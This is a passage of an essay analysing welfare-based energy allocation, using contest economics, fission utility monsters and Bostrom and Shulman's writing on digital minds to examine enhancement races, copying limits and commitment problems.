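Economists have studied a similar race in which people compete for something that already exists, such as a monopoly licence. In Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, each contender's chance of winning equals their spending divided by everyone's total spending. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that this fraction can also represent a share of the prize. The formula is then the same one that divides energy among the ten neighbours, with spending in place of capacity.

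Suppose the ten can spend energy to win larger shares of a prize of 100 units. Someone who spends G, when total spending is S, receives 100 × G/S. One more unit of spending raises this by 100(S − G)/S², so each contender gains by spending more until that figure falls to 1. If all ten spend the same amount, S is 10G, so G = 9. Each spends 9 units to receive 10, the same share they would have received if nobody had spent anything. The contest uses up 90 of the 100 units. With n contenders and a prize of V, each spends (n − 1)V/n², so two rivals waste half the prize and a hundred waste 99% of it.

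The race to enhance is less wasteful because people who double their capacity also get more out of the energy they already had. Corchón separates contests that create nothing of value, which a planner would stop, from contests such as research, which a planner might subsidize. Enhancement has features of both, since when all ten neighbours double their capacity, each gains a real benefit of 2.30, but the effort they put into keeping their shares is wasted.

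However, people can put in too much effort even when it produces real gains. Chung (1996), in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, extended Tullock's model so that each contender's effort makes the prize larger for everybody, and found that contenders still put in too much. In the settlement, Tomas's effort takes energy from his neighbours and gives them nothing in return, so there is even less reason to expect him to put in the right amount.

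Hirshleifer pointed out that Tullock's formula, in which success depends on the ratio between rivals' efforts, describes only one family of contests. In another, success depends on the difference between those efforts. Welfare-based allocation also departs from Tullock's formula when returns are constant and the leader takes everything.

### Faked capacity

Suppose Tomas persuades the settlement that his capacity has doubled when it hasn't changed. He still gets 18.2 units, but he benefits from them only as much as an ordinary person would, so he gains 0.60 while the others together lose 0.86. Total welfare falls by 0.26 even if the deception uses no resources. If all ten people do the same, they end up with 10 units each, and any resources they spent on deceiving one another are wasted, as in Tullock's contest.

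Faking is worth much less to Tomas than a real alteration, but it may be much cheaper and could begin before any real enhancement exists. It is also hard to resist, because if nine people exaggerate and Ruth is honest, she loses nearly half her energy.

Animals and people often prove hidden qualities through displays that are hard to fake. In a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom gives the example of the peacock, whose large tail is a handicap that only a fit bird can bear. Tomas might try something similar by publicly burning some of his energy to show how much he values the rest. This would prove nothing, because doubling the strength of all his pleasures and pains leaves his choices unchanged, and an impostor with an ordinary brain would make the display in exactly the same cases.

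Bostrom suggests that advanced beings might rely instead on auditors who inspect a client directly, much as lenders look at bank statements rather than expensive watches. An auditor could compare an upload's software before and after an alteration. This would expose someone who had changed nothing, but to measure a real change, the auditor would need an accepted theory of how much well-being different processes produce. People would also have a reason to alter whatever the auditors measured, whether or not it made them happier. Software is also easier to inspect than a living brain, so a digital mind might be able to document its capacity when Tomas, with the same capacity, could not.

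### An appointment to split in a hundred

The number of claimants can be as easy to manipulate as their capacity. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan imagine six people about to share a pie. A first slice, one sixth of the pie, gives anyone 32 units of pleasure, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so the whole pie gives one person 63. Equal slices produce the most pleasure if each of the six counts as one person. But one of them mentions that doctors will divide him into a hundred people next week. He says that the others are already talking to a hundred people who share a body, and asks for the whole pie.

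The other five lose 5 × 32, or 160, by giving up their slices. The man gains only 31, but if he is a hundred people, that counts as 3,100, so a maximizer should give him the whole pie. Average pleasure across all 105 people also rises, from 32 to 60. (The paper compares different figures for the average but reaches the same verdict.) The hundred enjoy the pie today, so the benefit doesn't depend on anything that happens after the split, including whether they remember it.

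The argument needs three assumptions:

- two or more people can share all their parts for a time
- people ought to produce as much well-being as possible
- well-being has to be added up person by person

The philosopher David Lewis defended the first as a solution to a puzzle about identity. If one person splits into two, the two cannot both be identical to the earlier person, since they are not identical to each other. Lewis answered that there were already two people before the split.

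Briggs and Nolan think maximizers have several possible replies. They could say that the man ceases to exist when he splits, and that a hundred new people take his place. They could accept the conclusion, as earlier utilitarians accepted surprising conclusions about whose interests count. Or they could add up the welfare of momentary stages of people instead of whole people. Only six stages are at the table, so the appointment makes no difference. But this last reply implies that a life that improves from misery to contentment is no better than the same life in reverse, and some philosophers think the improving life is plainly better.

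For the settlement, counting stages seems worth its drawbacks. Otherwise, anyone who expected to copy themselves as an upload could claim the extra energy in advance. If all six people at the table booked appointments to be split, each would again get one slice. They would also have to go through with the split, because cancelling would mean that each had been only one person all along.

Briggs and Nolan add a case in which splitting makes everybody worse off. A patient has a week to live, and a machine can divide her into two people who will each live out the week in chronic pain, with a life slightly more than half as good as hers would have been. A total utilitarian has to approve of this split, then of splitting each of the two again, and so on until the resulting people suffer so much that their lives are barely worth having. A race to split could likewise raise total welfare at every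 step while leaving every individual with a worse life than if nobody had split.

### Racing against software

The neighbours in the ten-person model all face the same costs, but Tomas and a digital mind would not. Suppose they compete for 100 units under Tullock's formula, and each step of improvement costs Tomas nine times as much as it costs the mind's designers. If each side chooses its best effort, as before, both spend 9 units. Tomas gets 10 and keeps 1 after costs, while the mind gets 90 and its side keeps 81. Two equal rivals would have spent 25 each, so a lopsided race wastes less, but only because the weaker side soon finds that trying harder isn't worth it.

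The gap widens further if the digital mind can be improved faster than Tomas. Suppose the two start with equal capacities and receive shares proportional to capacity. Designers double the mind's capacity every year, and medicine doubles Tomas's once in ten years. After a decade, the capacities are 1,024 and 2, and Tomas gets 0.2 of the 100 units. If he had done nothing, he would have got 0.1. These rates are invented, but designers can test a change to software and copy it everywhere within days, while Tomas needs time to recover from each operation and has only one brain to experiment on.

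Uploading would let Tomas improve faster, though he would still want to remain himself. Bostrom describes uploads who gradually hand over their mental functions to specialized modules, buying arithmetic from one supplier, conversation from another and decisions about their private lives from a third. Some uploads prefer to keep doing these things themselves, as Tomas would, and over time they lose out to the ones who don't.

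Bostrom's larger worry is that this kind of competition selects against well-being. If modules do the work most efficiently, society could become rich and technologically advanced with nobody conscious in it. Or its members might be conscious but spend their lives on repetitive work, because play, friendship and love no longer help anyone compete. People enjoy these things because they were useful to their ancestors, or at least did no harm, but they may not stay useful. Bostrom offers both outcomes as reasons not to assume that evolution will keep producing better lives, rather than as predictions.

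Bostrom proposes taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidizing minds that enjoy their existence, so that beings with worthwhile lives can compete. Welfare-based allocation would not reliably help those beings, because it is based on how much well-being a being would gain from the next unit of energy, not on how good its life is. The version of Tomas who made himself dependent on energy took everything Ruth had while reducing total well-being. Among beings that can redesign and copy themselves quickly, the rule would favour whichever type had the strongest claim, and some of those types might not be happy at all.

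### Limiting the reward for enhancement

The simplest way to stop the race is to stop rewarding enhancement, which a cut-off date would do by counting only the capacities people had on a certain day. Anyone who doubled their capacity later would keep 10 units, gain 2.30, and take nothing from the neighbours. People would then enhance themselves only when the change was worth having for its own sake. The settlement would lose the extra 0.34 it could have produced by moving energy to Tomas, but this is a small loss to accept for avoiding a race that could leave everybody worse off.

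The cut-off date has to be in the past. If a settlement announced in January measured everyone's capacity in December, it would set off the rush it was meant to prevent. New minds are a harder problem. If a mind that starts up after the date counts at its full capacity, an owner can delete last year's edition, start the latest one, and claim a larger share for it. The settlement could prevent this by giving each replacement only the share of the mind it replaced. But like the rule against counting chosen capacity, a cut-off would preserve whatever advantage digital minds had on that date.

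A cap would count capacity only up to a fixed level. It would limit the number of rounds but not prevent those below the cap. If the cap is 2 and doubling costs 2.60, all ten neighbours still double and regret it. Its main use may be to protect people from rivals who are already far ahead. When Ruth has a capacity of 1 and shares 100 units with a mind that has 9, she gets 10. With a cap of 2, she gets 33. Total welfare falls from 42.8 to 41.3, a fairly small loss for more than tripling her share. With constant returns, the cap would not help her, because the mind would still rank first.

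The settlement could also let people enhance themselves but charge them for the harm to others. In the ten-person model, Tomas would pay 0.86, so doubling would be worth 2.64 to him, exactly what it adds to the total. If the alteration cost 2.60, he would go ahead. The next person would gain 3.42 and owe 0.87, leaving 2.55, which is less than the alteration costs, so the enhancements would stop with Tomas. Similarly, Bostrom prefers taxes to bans because a tax lets people continue a harmful activity where it brings the greatest benefit.

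But if Tomas can pay only in energy, compensating his neighbours in full means returning the 0.9 units each of them lost, which puts everyone back to 10. The charge would then have the same effect as a fixed share. It does more only if he can pay in another way, such as by working for his neighbours or giving them things they value as much as the lost energy. The settlement would also have to measure how much welfare everyone had lost, so a charge depends on accurate measurement as much as the original rule does.

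### Rules for copying

Any limit on enhancement has to cover copying as well. If Tomas is an upload and makes one copy of himself, there are eleven equal claimants with 9.1 units each. He and his copy together hold 18.2 units, and the other nine lose the same amount as if he had doubled his capacity.

Copying can also go on for much longer. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in a matter of days. Even a civilization that spread through space at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, and a population that keeps doubling will eventually overtake that. Economic growth therefore can't pay for a guaranteed income if anyone is free to create more recipients.

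Shulman and Bostrom mention three ways to restrain copying. One is to require anyone who makes a copy to post a bond that covers its needs. This works well if the settlement owes each resident only a minimum. Under welfare-based allocation, though, the copy may have a claim to far more than it needs. If it can live on one unit but is entitled to nine, a bond for one unit leaves the neighbours to supply the other eight, so the bond would have to cover all nine.

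A quota of permits limits the total directly, but people may then compete for the permits. Lobbying is one of Corchón's examples of a contest, and residents could waste much of the permits' value trying to influence whoever hands them out. Giving everyone the same number of permits, or allocating them by lottery, would avoid most of this.

The remaining idea is to treat energy like votes. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves, societies would change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most clones. One way is for a person to share a single vote with all their copies. Under a similar rule for energy, Tomas and nine copies would divide his 10 units between them. Copying himself would not get him any of his neighbours' energy, but he could still do it for other reasons. The weakness is that his decision would leave the copies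 badly off, since with one unit each they would all have a welfare of zero. To protect them, the settlement would also need a bond, or a limit on how thinly anyone could divide a share.

Sharing votes also matters because digital minds that multiplied quickly could otherwise repeal every other rule described here. Shulman and Bostrom note that under ordinary democratic principles, such minds would soon be a large majority and would control both transfer payments and property law. To test whether restrictions of this kind are fair, Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same powers. A limit on copying seems to pass this test if it applies both to Tomas as an upload and to the digital mind.

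### Why a maximizer would break its promise

Suppose the settlement adopts a cut-off date but still aims to maximize total welfare. Doubling his capacity would cost Tomas 3 and gain him only 2.30 if his share stayed at 10 units, so he won't do it if he expects the rule to hold. But he may doubt that it will. Once he has doubled his capacity, the cost can't be recovered, and moving energy to him would raise total welfare by 0.34, so a settlement that maximizes welfare would want to break the rule. If Tomas expects that, he doubles his capacity to gain 3.50 before the cost, and total welfare falls by 0.36 after it.

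The economist James Buchanan described a related problem in 1975 in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. As the online economics magazine ProMarket explains it, a Samaritan gives money to someone who then chooses not to work. Refusing to help would push him to find work, but the Samaritan would have to watch him go hungry first. Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" to bear this short-term pain, and that helpers needed what he called strategic courage. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage.

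Unlike Buchanan's recipient, Tomas is not idle, and his alteration makes him better off even without help. But both can change how much good the next gift would do. The parallel is closest for the Tomas who made himself dependent on energy, because refusing him means watching him suffer, whereas refusing the happy Tomas means only passing up a small improvement.

Moving last can sometimes work well for someone who wants to help. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, compares Buchanan's problem with Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem. Suppose a selfish child can do something that costs him 4 and brings his parent 10. If the parent always divides the family's income equally afterwards, the child ends up 3 better off. Because the parent decides last, the child has a selfish reason to act for the good of the family.

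Dijkstra shows that a benefactor who moves last gets the best outcome only if the recipients cannot change how much the benefactor has to give up to make them better off. The child cannot change this, since a dollar for him always costs the family a dollar. Enhancement does change it. When Tomas has 10 units of energy, raising his welfare by 0.1 takes about one more unit before the alteration and half a unit afterwards. A benefactor who moves first gets the best outcome only if what the recipients do has no net effect on anyone else, which is true of enhancement once shares are fixed. Dijkstra also treats a government that maximizes welfare as a benefactor. On this reasoning, a settlement meant to maximize welfare should fix shares before anyone enhances themselves and leave no power to revise them.

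That power is hard to give up. ProMarket reports that Buchanan looked to constitutional rules that everyone had agreed to. The settlement could also hand the decision to an official whose only duty is to apply the original shares. Either arrangement would last only as long as people were willing to keep it, and the pressure to change it would grow with the capacities it ignored. If returns were constant and a mind were a thousand times as efficient as Ruth, every unit she received would seem to waste 99.9% of the benefit it could produce.

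Digital minds might be better at keeping promises than people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreed arrangement and to pass that wish on to the minds they design. They ask whether it is objectionable to secure a mind's consent by choosing its preferences in advance, since many people would object to engineering obedient children. They see two differences between the cases. A programmer has to give a mind some preferences, while parents can leave their children's genes to chance. And a mind designed as a whole might feel no conflict between respect for humans and its other wishes. These points make the proposal less troubling, but a mind that gave up a much better life under the arrangement might still ask why its designers wanted it to agree.

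Bostrom argues that if one society gives up some productivity to protect worthwhile lives while its rivals do not, the rivals gradually outgrow it, and the same selection then operates between whole societies. He concludes that only a "singleton," a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process permanently. A singleton could be a democratic world government or just a moral code that everyone reliably enforced. He also warns that it could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.
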